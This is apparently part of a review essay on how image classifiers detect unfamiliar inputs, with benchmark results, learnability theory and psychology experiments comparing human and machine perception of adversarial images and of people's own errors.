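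The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for some of the methods. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ASH (activation shaping) alters the signals in a late layer before computing a score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
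| Same, after temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 83.7 | 90.8 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 82.9 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Learned confidence | 89.8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 84.8 | 89.0 | not tested | not tested |

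On ImageNet-1K, the best score in the table is much better than softmax confidence for far pictures but only about two points better for near ones. Learned confidence helps a little on CIFAR-10, where DeVries and Taylor tested it, but does worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, it scores nearly nine points lower than softmax confidence for both near and far pictures. DeVries and Taylor's test may also have been too easy, since it included resized pictures of a kind that Zhang and colleagues exclude because they contain obvious artefacts.

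The largest logit beats softmax confidence by four points on far pictures, so the level of this ResNet-50's logits contains information that the softmax discards. But for one ImageNet classifier in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), the largest logit did worse than softmax confidence on far pictures, scoring 74% against 82%. Energy scored 53%, hardly better than chance.

ASH transfers even less well between networks. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it averaged 45% on a transformer called Swin-T, which is worse than guessing, while softmax confidence averaged 82%. A detector's score can also depend heavily on the kind of foreign picture. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ViM, which combines features and logits, scored 98% on a collection of textures but only 66% on SSB-hard, a collection of pictures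 closely related to ImageNet's, where softmax confidence scored 72%. An engineer who doesn't know what strange pictures to expect can't easily choose among these detectors.

Some newer networks are better calibrated, but that doesn't guarantee that they will reject things outside their listed classes. Temperature scaling, which improves calibration, raises the AUROC for near pictures on ImageNet-1K by just one point.

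The hardest recent test uses mislabelled pictures from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined ImageNet test pictures that earlier reviewers could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray". They then tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight classifiers, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar pictures.

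| Foreign pictures | Share wrongly accepted by EVA02-L's best detector |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, checked by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Unlisted things from ImageNet's own test set | 65.0% |

These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results. The result for ImageNet-O, the collection with the photosphere, is still encouraging compared with the near-chance results of some older networks, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose its pictures to fool ResNet-50, not EVA02-L.

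Detection has improved little on the nearest cases. ResNet-50, with its own best detector, accepted 80% of the same pictures, compared with EVA02-L's 65%. EVA02-L makes 44% fewer labelling errors than ResNet-50 on familiar pictures, but it accepts only 19% fewer of these foreign ones. People had also let these pictures into ImageNet under the wrong labels, so machines aren't alone in failing to notice that a Denison barb isn't an electric ray.

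### Can a detector be learned from familiar pictures?

Hein and colleagues argue that no detector that uses only a ReLU network's output can identify inputs far enough from the training data. Confidence approaches 100% as inputs move farther away, so they eventually pass any cut-off below 100%. A cut-off on the largest logit has the same problem, since that logit usually keeps growing too.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover images, and the argument doesn't apply to detectors that measure distances between features. But it shows that a reject option can't be a general guarantee if it relies on a score that can rise without limit on inputs that should be rejected.

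In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask more broadly whether any method that learns from familiar examples alone can get close to the best possible detector, whatever the foreign inputs turn out to be. They prove that no method can if the foreign inputs can be anything at all, because these might overlap with the familiar ones, and that in many cases no method can even when there is no overlap.

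A training set might contain many terriers and no poodles. Poodles may belong with the familiar pictures and be missing only by chance, or they may be foreign. The training set is the same in both cases, so a detector that learns only from it has no basis for deciding whether poodles are foreign.

For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that when familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when the foreign pictures clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

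Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a somewhat more hopeful result by no longer requiring one fixed number of training examples to be enough in every case. If familiar and foreign inputs are always more than some known distance apart, detection works by accepting only inputs within that distance of a training example. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and it accepts nearly all familiar ones once there are enough examples. But detection can still be impossible if the two kinds don't overlap but have no guaranteed gap between them.

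These results fit the benchmarks fairly well, since detectors do much better on far pictures than on near ones. But the distance rule depends on a useful measure of distance. Distances between raw pixels work badly for photographs, so in practice the rule has to use distances between features, and those features have to differ between familiar and foreign pictures.

### Is the signal there to read?

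Li and colleagues argue that a network's features do not always differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. A classifier learns to tell its classes apart but may never learn what separates them from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and a detector based on feature distance scored an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance.

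They also complain that softmax confidence reflects how sure the network is about which listed class an image belongs to, while the engineer wants to know whether it belongs to any of them. Many ImageNet photographs contain several listed objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate such photographs from pictures of unlisted things, the AUROC was only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures caused the opposite problem, because the network labelled them as confidently as ordinary photographs.

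A detector can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what is wanted, as the high scores on far pictures show. A more serious problem for this view is that the network may hold only part of the signal. Li and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign pictures, although a real detector has no foreign pictures to train on. Even with this help, the classifier couldn't separate the two completely. For the largest network they tested, its AUROC on a difficult collection was more than 5 points below perfect.

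Large networks seem to contain most of the signal, though part of it is missing. Ordinary detectors did clearly worse than this specially trained one, mainly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions among the features, a standard distance detector improved by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them required knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar image to look for.

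Rozumnyi and colleagues found much the same with image-text models. These models compare a picture with captions, so the researchers could add names of unlisted things and reject any picture that matched one of those names better than any listed class. When they added the correct names for their 655 pictures, the eight models wrongly accepted 14% of the pictures on average. With about 19,600 names suggested by a language model, they wrongly accepted 59%. The models could distinguish a Denison barb from an electric ray, but only when "Denison barb" was among the options.

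### Whether a cut-off counts as self-monitoring

Learned confidence seems to be a modest form of self-monitoring, if self-monitoring only means judging whether one's own interpretation is likely to be right. The network produces a label and a separate estimate of whether that label is correct, like a volunteer in an experiment who presses a key and then rates how sure she is. Softmax confidence is a weaker candidate because it is only the strength of the winning answer.

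The warning signal from a feature-distance detector may still count as the network's own, even though the detector is a separate program added by an engineer. If Fleming is right, people also track their confidence with processes partly separate from those that made the judgement. A bigger problem is that the detector relies on the features the network has already learned. If those features don't distinguish a dog from a cat, checking them again won't reveal the mistake.

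A single score also doesn't show why something is wrong. A score of 0.2 might mean that the picture is blurred, that it contains several listed objects, or that it shows the surface of the sun. A sharper photograph would help with the blur, and naming all the objects would be sensible if there were several, but neither would help with the sun. Ensembles can separate some of these cases, but they don't identify which part of the picture caused the problem. The second look that Tsotsos describes needs that information, because a person who goes back to check the colour of the square has to know that she was unsure about the square.

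## The view that people can see what the machine saw

When a network labels a pattern of red stripes "baseball", the label seems absurd partly because a person would say "red stripes on white" or "nothing". But the network has to pick from a list of labels. A fairer comparison would make the person choose from the same kind of list. Psychologists have tried this, and some conclude that the machine's labels are less strange than they look.

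### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people in total. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine sometimes gave surprising answers about pictures, and asked them to guess which answer it had given. Nobody had designed the pictures to affect people.

The first experiments used 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet. Two hundred participants saw each picture with two labels, AlexNet's own and a label taken at random from the other 47 pictures. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 pictures.

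People could have done this by matching colours, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. So Zhou and Firestone asked another 200 people to choose between AlexNet's top two labels, which for the blob were "bagel" and then "pretzel". This was harder, but 91% of participants still picked the top label more often than chance.

A third group saw all 48 labels at once, and 88% of the participants matched AlexNet more often than chance. For 63% of the pictures, AlexNet's label was among the five that participants chose most often, compared with about 10% by chance. A fourth group saw the same labels but answered only the question "What is this?", with no mention of guessing a machine's answer. In that group, 90% beat chance, so the agreement doesn't depend on people trying to think like a machine.

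The next experiment used eight images of coloured static. Participants saw a label, such as "robin", beside five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched it best. They chose the right one more often than chance for all eight labels. But someone who looked very closely could find a small object-like shape in each static image, often near the centre.

The last three experiments used adversarial examples: handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that the classifier labelled "power drill". In each experiment, 83% to 89% of participants did better than chance at guessing the machine's wrong label.

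Zhou and Firestone doubt this would work for the subtlest adversarial examples, such as a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after thousands of tiny changes. But they argue that any failure may reflect the limits of human eyes and computer screens more than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

### Looking like a bagel and being one

Zhou and Firestone explain their results by the everyday distinction between what something looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can say which they mean, but a classifier has only one kind of output for both. On this account, "bagel" is a sensible judgement about what the blob resembles, and it seems absurd only because we read it as a claim about what the blob is.

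*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) turns this into a general argument by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does with that knowledge under particular constraints. Babies look longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they may know that things fall and drop their toys simply because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for similar constraints. AlexNet has no way to output "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one", so its failure to do so doesn't show that it treats the picture as a real crossword puzzle.

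A fair test can also confirm a difference between people and networks. Firestone's example is deciding whether two shapes are the same, which is trivial for people. Nine networks did little or no better than chance, even though they chose between the same two answers as people did. The researchers who found this blamed the networks' feed-forward design. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, report that visual reasoning tasks may not require feedback, so it is doubtful that the failure supports the return pass Tsotsos proposes.

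Nguyen and colleagues gave networks an extra class that was close to a "none of these" option, but it didn't reliably make them reject nonsense. A person could use such an option at once, without first studying thousands of examples of nonsense. The lack of this option is probably part of the problem, but networks also seem to lack some of the ability needed to use it, since Li and colleagues found that networks' features don't fully separate familiar pictures from foreign ones.

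### How strong the agreement was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that most of the percentages above are shares of participants, not shares of answers. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average. A participant with two or more matches therefore counted as agreeing with the machine, and so did half of those with exactly one. If every participant guessed at random, this measure would show about 45% agreement.

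The measure can show that people do better than chance, but not by how much. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of answers that matched the machine's. The table lists these averages beside the original counts.

| Pictures and choices | Guessing | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
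| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Static, eight images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 3D objects with a misleading texture, two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

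None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched AlexNet on half of the pictures. A small number of pictures account for much of the agreement. One that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chain-link fence, so it is hardly a fooling image. For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using obvious features to rule out labels that didn't fit. They tested this with ten of the pictures, all of which a network had labelled with over 99% confidence, and gave people four labels to choose from for each. Half of the 200 participants saw the network's label with three random ones, and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The other half saw it with three labels that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For a picture containing a bright orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano",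 these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

This is a strong reply, because "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" were also among the network's 1,000 classes, and it still put over 99% of the probability on "volcano". Zhou and Firestone's test against AlexNet's second choice doesn't fully answer the point, since the label a network ranks second isn't always the one that people find most tempting.

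The choice of picture mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made several fooling images for each class. When participants saw the one that other people had judged most like its class, agreement was well above chance. When they saw the one judged least like it, agreement fell below chance, although the network was equally confident in both. People also did no better than chance on static that fooled digit classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues then made new static images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people didn't match any of them to its label more often than chance.

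A final experiment used 20 patterned images on which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People should have found these images easier if they relied on the same features as the networks, but they didn't. When the rival labels also fitted the picture, people agreed with the networks less often than chance would predict.

That last result counts against the view less than it seems to. The researchers chose the three rival labels because they suited the pictures, guided by names that 20 other people had suggested, so it is not surprising that people tended to pick them. The experiments with all 48 labels avoid this problem, and in those, people chose AlexNet's label about five times as often as they would have by guessing.

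So Zhou and Firestone seem to be right that people can see some of what led to the label. This is usually enough to narrow down the options, but not to pick out the machine's answer. The results also depend on the kind of image, and some static contains nothing that people can use.

### Slight changes that sway people

Other researchers have asked whether subtle adversarial changes affect people directly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed changes that fooled several networks at once, taking into account the early stages of human vision. People who saw the changed pictures for about 70 milliseconds were more likely to choose the wrong class. According to Dujmović and colleagues, their accuracy fell by less than 10%.

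People make mistakes anyway when they see a picture only briefly, and large changes can hide useful parts of it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* by using smaller changes and giving people unlimited time. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks label it "cat" and the other to make networks choose a different class. They asked participants which copy looked more like a cat.

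The question is odd, but people's answers leaned the same way as the networks'. In three such experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants chose the predicted picture roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The smallest change altered each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the experiment with two target classes, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to design the changes made it on 85.3%.

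Inattention may explain some of the gap, since it pulls people's answers towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor. They conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to some subtle statistical patterns in natural images. That seems right, but the patterns influence the networks far more. Participants made few mistakes when they had to name what a single altered picture showed. They still recognised the omelette as an omelette, and the cat-like pattern only affected their answers when they had no other basis for choosing.

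### Images that only a network recognises

Instead of asking whether people can guess a network's wrong label, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of coloured light, that people can't tell apart. They made them as follows:

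1. Show the network a photograph and record the numbers that one of its layers produces.
2. Start again with random noise and compare the numbers it produces in that layer with the recorded ones.
3. Change the noise little by little until the two sets of numbers nearly match.
4. Keep the image only if the match is far closer than for two unrelated photographs and the network gives both pictures the same label.

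In a feed-forward network, two pictures that match at one layer also match at every later one. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should still recognise the object in the metamer.

Participants chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They usually recognised metamers from the early layers of ten standard image networks, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers. Many of the last-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's answers showed no reliable pattern. This counts against the forced-choice argument, because participants had a short list of labels and still couldn't pick the network's label.

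Training networks without labels, or training them to rely less on texture, didn't solve the problem. Training against adversarial examples made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Feather and colleagues point out that choosing from only 16 options inflates people's scores, because they can rule some out even when a picture is badly distorted.

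The result also gives less reason to hope that networks contain a hidden warning signal. If a noise-like image and a photograph produce nearly the same numbers in the second-to-last layer, a detector that reads only that layer can't distinguish them. But earlier layers may still respond differently to the two images, and metamers, like fooling images, come from a deliberate search.

When people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, rather than a general difference between machines and people.

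Nobody appears to have repeated Zhou and Firestone's experiments with the classifiers of 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which tested four classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. It used artificial images that contained object-like shapes instead of static or stripes. A search program looked for images that two classifiers labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each of the 1,008 images.

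Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These figures are close to 50% partly because the two classifiers always disagreed about the image, so whichever label a person chose matched only one of them, and their average had to be 50%. The result does show that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. One that matched people well could have scored over 85%.

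The results for 17 other classifiers, which Reznik and colleagues hadn't used to make the images, are easier to interpret. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So even on images chosen to be contentious, the classifiers often made the same judgment as a person, though less often than another person would. Classifiers that resisted attacks better didn't agree with people any more often.

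### A matching label without matching confidence

Firestone suggests that a person, like AlexNet, might be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best label available without being confident that the picture is a crossword puzzle. If so, even 99% confidence might be reasonable.

The experiments don't support this view for most of the pictures. Zhou and Firestone didn't ask participants how sure they were, but when participants chose from 48 labels, their answers for most pictures varied widely. If people can't agree on which label fits best, 99% confidence in any one label is too high, even when the question is only about resemblance. A few pictures, such as the chain-link fence, are exceptions.

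Zhou and Firestone also suggest treating people's answers to the static images as votes and putting them through a softmax, which could turn a modest lead into high confidence. If 48 of 167 people chose one option and the other seven options got 17 votes each, a softmax of the vote counts would give the winner almost 100%. A softmax of the vote shares, 29% against about 10% each, would give it only 15%. The result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, so it doesn't show that the group was confident in any useful sense.

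People can also see a feature without relying on it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would categorise things by such features even if they could recognise them. In the bagel example, they apparently don't. A person can see the golden curve that led to the label, agree that "bagel" is the best of the options, and still know that the picture doesn't show a bagel.

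The forced choice in these experiments gives participants no way to report that none of the labels is right, so the results can't show whether people would notice.

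## Whether people notice when they misperceive

Tsotsos's argument about the double take assumes that people usually realise when they have misread a scene. Psychologists have tested how well people judge their own perception, though rarely with the kind of nonsense picture that fools a classifier. People tend to doubt their ordinary mistakes, but they can also trust their perception of stripes that never reached their eyes, and fail to notice a gorilla they are looking straight at.

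### Doubt about ordinary mistakes

Researchers have asked people to rate their confidence in experiments since early work by Peirce and Jastrow, according to *Global visual confidence* (Lee, de Gardelle and Mamassian, 2021). In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025), 60 people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 with noise added and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The digits came from MNIST, the dataset used to train LeNet.

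On the easier pictures, the average confidence rating was 3.66 for right answers and 2.68 for wrong ones. On the harder pictures, it was 3.39 and 2.74. So people tended to be more confident on the pictures they got right. The gap was wider on the easier pictures, where people were surer of their right answers and slightly less sure of their wrong ones. They were probably less sure of the wrong ones because someone who misreads a clear digit has usually seen some sign of the correct one.

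Still, people rated their confidence in their mistakes at about 2.7 on average, which is above the middle of the scale, so they made many errors with a fair amount of confidence. The ratings aren't probabilities, though, and comparing them with accuracy wouldn't show whether people were overconfident.

*Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention* reports that when something automatically draws a person's attention, her confidence reflects the resulting change in how well she sees. But confidence is sometimes too low. According to *Knowing that you know that you know?*, people looking at very ambiguous stimuli can answer better than chance while having no confidence in their answers.

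This is good evidence that people monitor their perception, but like the moving-dots experiment, it covers only mistakes in choosing among listed options. Every picture showed one of the eight digits, so nobody knows how the participants would have reacted to the static that LeNet labelled as digits.

### Trusting what the eye did not see

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because that part of the retina has no light-sensitive cells. People don't see a hole there. In a demonstration from *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions*, the viewer closes her left eye, looks at a cross about 40 centimetres away and moves her head slightly until a black disc to the right of the cross vanishes. The brain fills the gap with a guess based on the surroundings, so lines that run up to the blind spot, for example, seem to continue across it.

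*Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people trust this guess less than real sight. Participants wore glasses that let the researchers show a picture to only one eye. They saw a striped disc on the left and another on the right, and had to choose the one with unbroken stripes. Sometimes a disc had a small patch of perpendicular stripes in its centre.

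In the critical trials, the centre of one disc fell on the blind spot of the eye that saw it, so it looked unbroken whether or not it had a patch. The centre of the other disc was fully visible. If both discs looked unbroken, the visible one was the safer choice, because only the disc on the blind spot could have an unseen patch.

People were about 14% more likely to choose the disc on the blind spot, although the researchers had expected them either to prefer the visible disc or to choose at random. When a patch was visible, participants in the first experiment chose correctly 98.8% of the time, so they had understood the task.

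Three other explanations seem unlikely:

- **A better part of the eye.** The blind spot lies in the outer half of each eye's field of view, where vision is somewhat sharper. People did slightly prefer discs in other parts of that half, but the preference at the blind spot was about 9% stronger.
- **A habit of choosing that side.** When the researchers asked for the disc with a patch, people switched and favoured the disc outside the blind spot by about 8%. This was again the worse choice, since only the other disc could have a hidden patch.
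- **Learning from earlier trials.** People never see a patch at the blind spot, so they might learn that discs there are always unbroken. But when the researchers also stopped showing patches at a comparison position above it, the preference there was about 6%, not clearly different from zero, compared with 14.5% at the blind spot.

When people in Ehinger and colleagues' experiment had to rely on one of two identical-looking discs, they showed a modest preference for the one they had less reason to trust. The experiment recorded choices, not confidence ratings, so it doesn't show that people felt sure about the filled-in stripes.

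One possible explanation, which Ehinger and colleagues call speculative, is that the brain predicts what each part of a scene should look like and registers a mismatch as an error. The blind spot sends no signal that could contradict the prediction, so the brain's guess there would seem unusually reliable. If this is right, the brain treats a missing signal as agreement, when a good monitor should treat it as a reason for doubt.

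In dim light, the cells at the centre of the retina stop responding. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports that people are also overconfident about what they then see in the centre of their vision, and suggests that a general preference for content the brain fills in could explain this.

But *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* finds that people have low confidence in what they perceive when one object hides part of another. This may differ from the blind spot because people can see the object in front, so they know that something is missing, while nothing in the scene reveals the blind spot. If so, people notice missing visual information when the scene contains a sign of it, but they lack a general sense of how much their eyes have received.

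The evidence on the edges of vision is more divided. Some psychologists argue that people overestimate what they see there, because they report faint patterns too readily. *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* concludes instead that people have too little confidence in what they see there. Its participants made one judgement about the centre of their vision and another about the edge, then chose which they were more confident about. Both findings could be true, because people can report a pattern too readily and still be underconfident that the report is right. The edges of vision therefore provide weaker evidence of failed monitoring than the blind-spot experiments do.

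### Missing what is in plain view

People who concentrate on a task often miss unexpected objects, a failure that psychologists call inattentional blindness. Rosenfeld said that a person would probably notice an elephant in a room, but that depends on what the person is doing.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five radiology papers on this. In the best known, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The last set included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it.

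Experience doesn't protect people from this. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked professional analysts and novices to compare prints. The analysts were more likely to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen take this as a sign of skill, since experts learn to ignore whatever doesn't help with the comparison.

That seems fair for gorillas in fingerprints, but it is less reassuring when the missed object matters to the task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked at road scenes for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. 10% failed to report an unexpected child running towards the road, and more than half failed to report an unexpected person standing close to it.

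These failures differ from a classifier's confident errors because nobody labelled the gorilla as something else, so the radiologists had no wrong answer to doubt. But they also didn't notice that the scan made no sense, and the ability to notice this is what networks supposedly lack. Comparing the radiologists with the detectors in the elephant experiment is slightly unfair to people, because the detectors had to label everything in the living room, while the radiologists were only looking for nodules.

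People also overrate this ability. In change blindness, a person misses a large change in a scene, for example because it happens during a cut in a film. Levin and colleagues (2000) described such changes to people and asked whether they would notice them. Most said they would, although few viewers in earlier experiments had. They misjudged their own eyesight in general, which may explain why it seems so obvious that a person would spot the elephant.

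### Knowing better and still seeing it

With most visual illusions, people can recognize that they are misperceiving, but this doesn't change what they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the one with arrowheads pointing inwards looks longer than the one with arrowheads pointing outwards. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both lines and believes they are equal.

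She judges the lines correctly because she has used the ruler or read about the illusion, but she still misperceives them, and looking again gives her the same wrong impression. Tsotsos's second look can therefore fix an error that came from a hurried or muddled first look, such as a mistake about the colour of the square, but not one that the visual system makes every time.

It also shows an advantage people have over a plain classifier. A person can say that one line looks longer and also that it isn't. A classifier, as Firestone points out, has only one kind of output. If that output is wrong, the classifier has no other judgement to correct it with.

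In Anton syndrome, a rare and extreme failure of monitoring, people who have lost their sight deny that they are blind. Their blindness usually results from damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain. They may describe a room that isn't in front of them, or blame poor lighting when they walk into furniture. Because these patients have serious brain damage, their behaviour is little guide to how often healthy people miss their own errors. But the syndrome suggests that people don't automatically notice when they lose visual information, and that noticing depends on processes that can also fail.

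### Whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

A more direct test than comparing different experiments, as we have done so far, is to show people and networks the same pictures and check whether they get the same ones wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures this with error consistency.

Suppose a person and a network each label 80% of the pictures correctly. Even if their errors have nothing in common, both will be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time by chance. Error consistency measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

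$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two agree on 84% of the pictures, $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

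Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The average $\kappa$ was 0.33 between two people but 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person, whose errors therefore coincided only slightly more often than chance would predict. Networks' errors were much more similar to one another. On line drawings, $\kappa$ reached 0.79 between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, two networks with quite different designs.

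CORnet-S is a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, with recurrent connections that ResNet-50 lacks. Its consistency with people was also 0.07, and its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.71, so the recurrent connections had not made its errors more human. This counts against the idea that any kind of recurrence would be enough. It doesn't test Tsotsos's own mechanism, because CORnet-S doesn't trace a response back to its source as selective tuning would.

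*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyzes later data from 52 networks, gives a simple way to interpret these numbers. If two observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. A $\kappa$ of 0.33 is like copying a third of the answers.

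The measure is noisy, though. With 400 pictures, the range of plausible values for $\kappa$ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures. They also show that $\kappa$ can't be high if one observer is much more accurate than the other, so a network can seem less human just because it makes fewer mistakes. After accounting for the noise, they still found that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people, but many reported differences between networks were too small to trust.

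More recent models come closer to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested a large version of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, on 17 kinds of distorted or altered pictures. They found that slightly blurring the pictures made the model's errors much more like people's. The table also includes the previous record holder, Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier.

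| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Earlier researchers had suggested that Imagen made human-like errors because it had learned to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking the input of OpenCLIP, which can't generate pictures, to the same size produced an even larger effect.

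Their explanation is that people don't receive all the fine detail either. The optics of the eye blur the image, and early stages of vision pass on even less detail when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. Blurring gives the model roughly the same input. Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy to match people's, which makes a high $\kappa$ easier to reach and may account for some of the improvement.

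If Wolff and colleagues are right, much of the difference between human and machine errors came from an unequal test, the kind of constraint Firestone wants comparisons to allow for. But *LAION-C* (2025), which uses a newer set of unusual pictures, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 and concludes that people and machines still behave quite differently.

People saw each picture only briefly in these experiments, and in the tests that Wolff and colleagues used, a noise pattern followed each one to interrupt recurrent processing. People and networks differed in which pictures they misread even though people had little chance to check their first impressions. This suggests that people's first impressions already differ from the networks' outputs, which fits the suspicion that people handle the elephant better because they recognise it better, not because they catch a mistake.

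Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one is "cat" and the other is "truck". It also doesn't measure confidence, so two observers who failed on the same pictures would count as consistent even if only one of them had any doubt.

### Human patterns of confidence in networks

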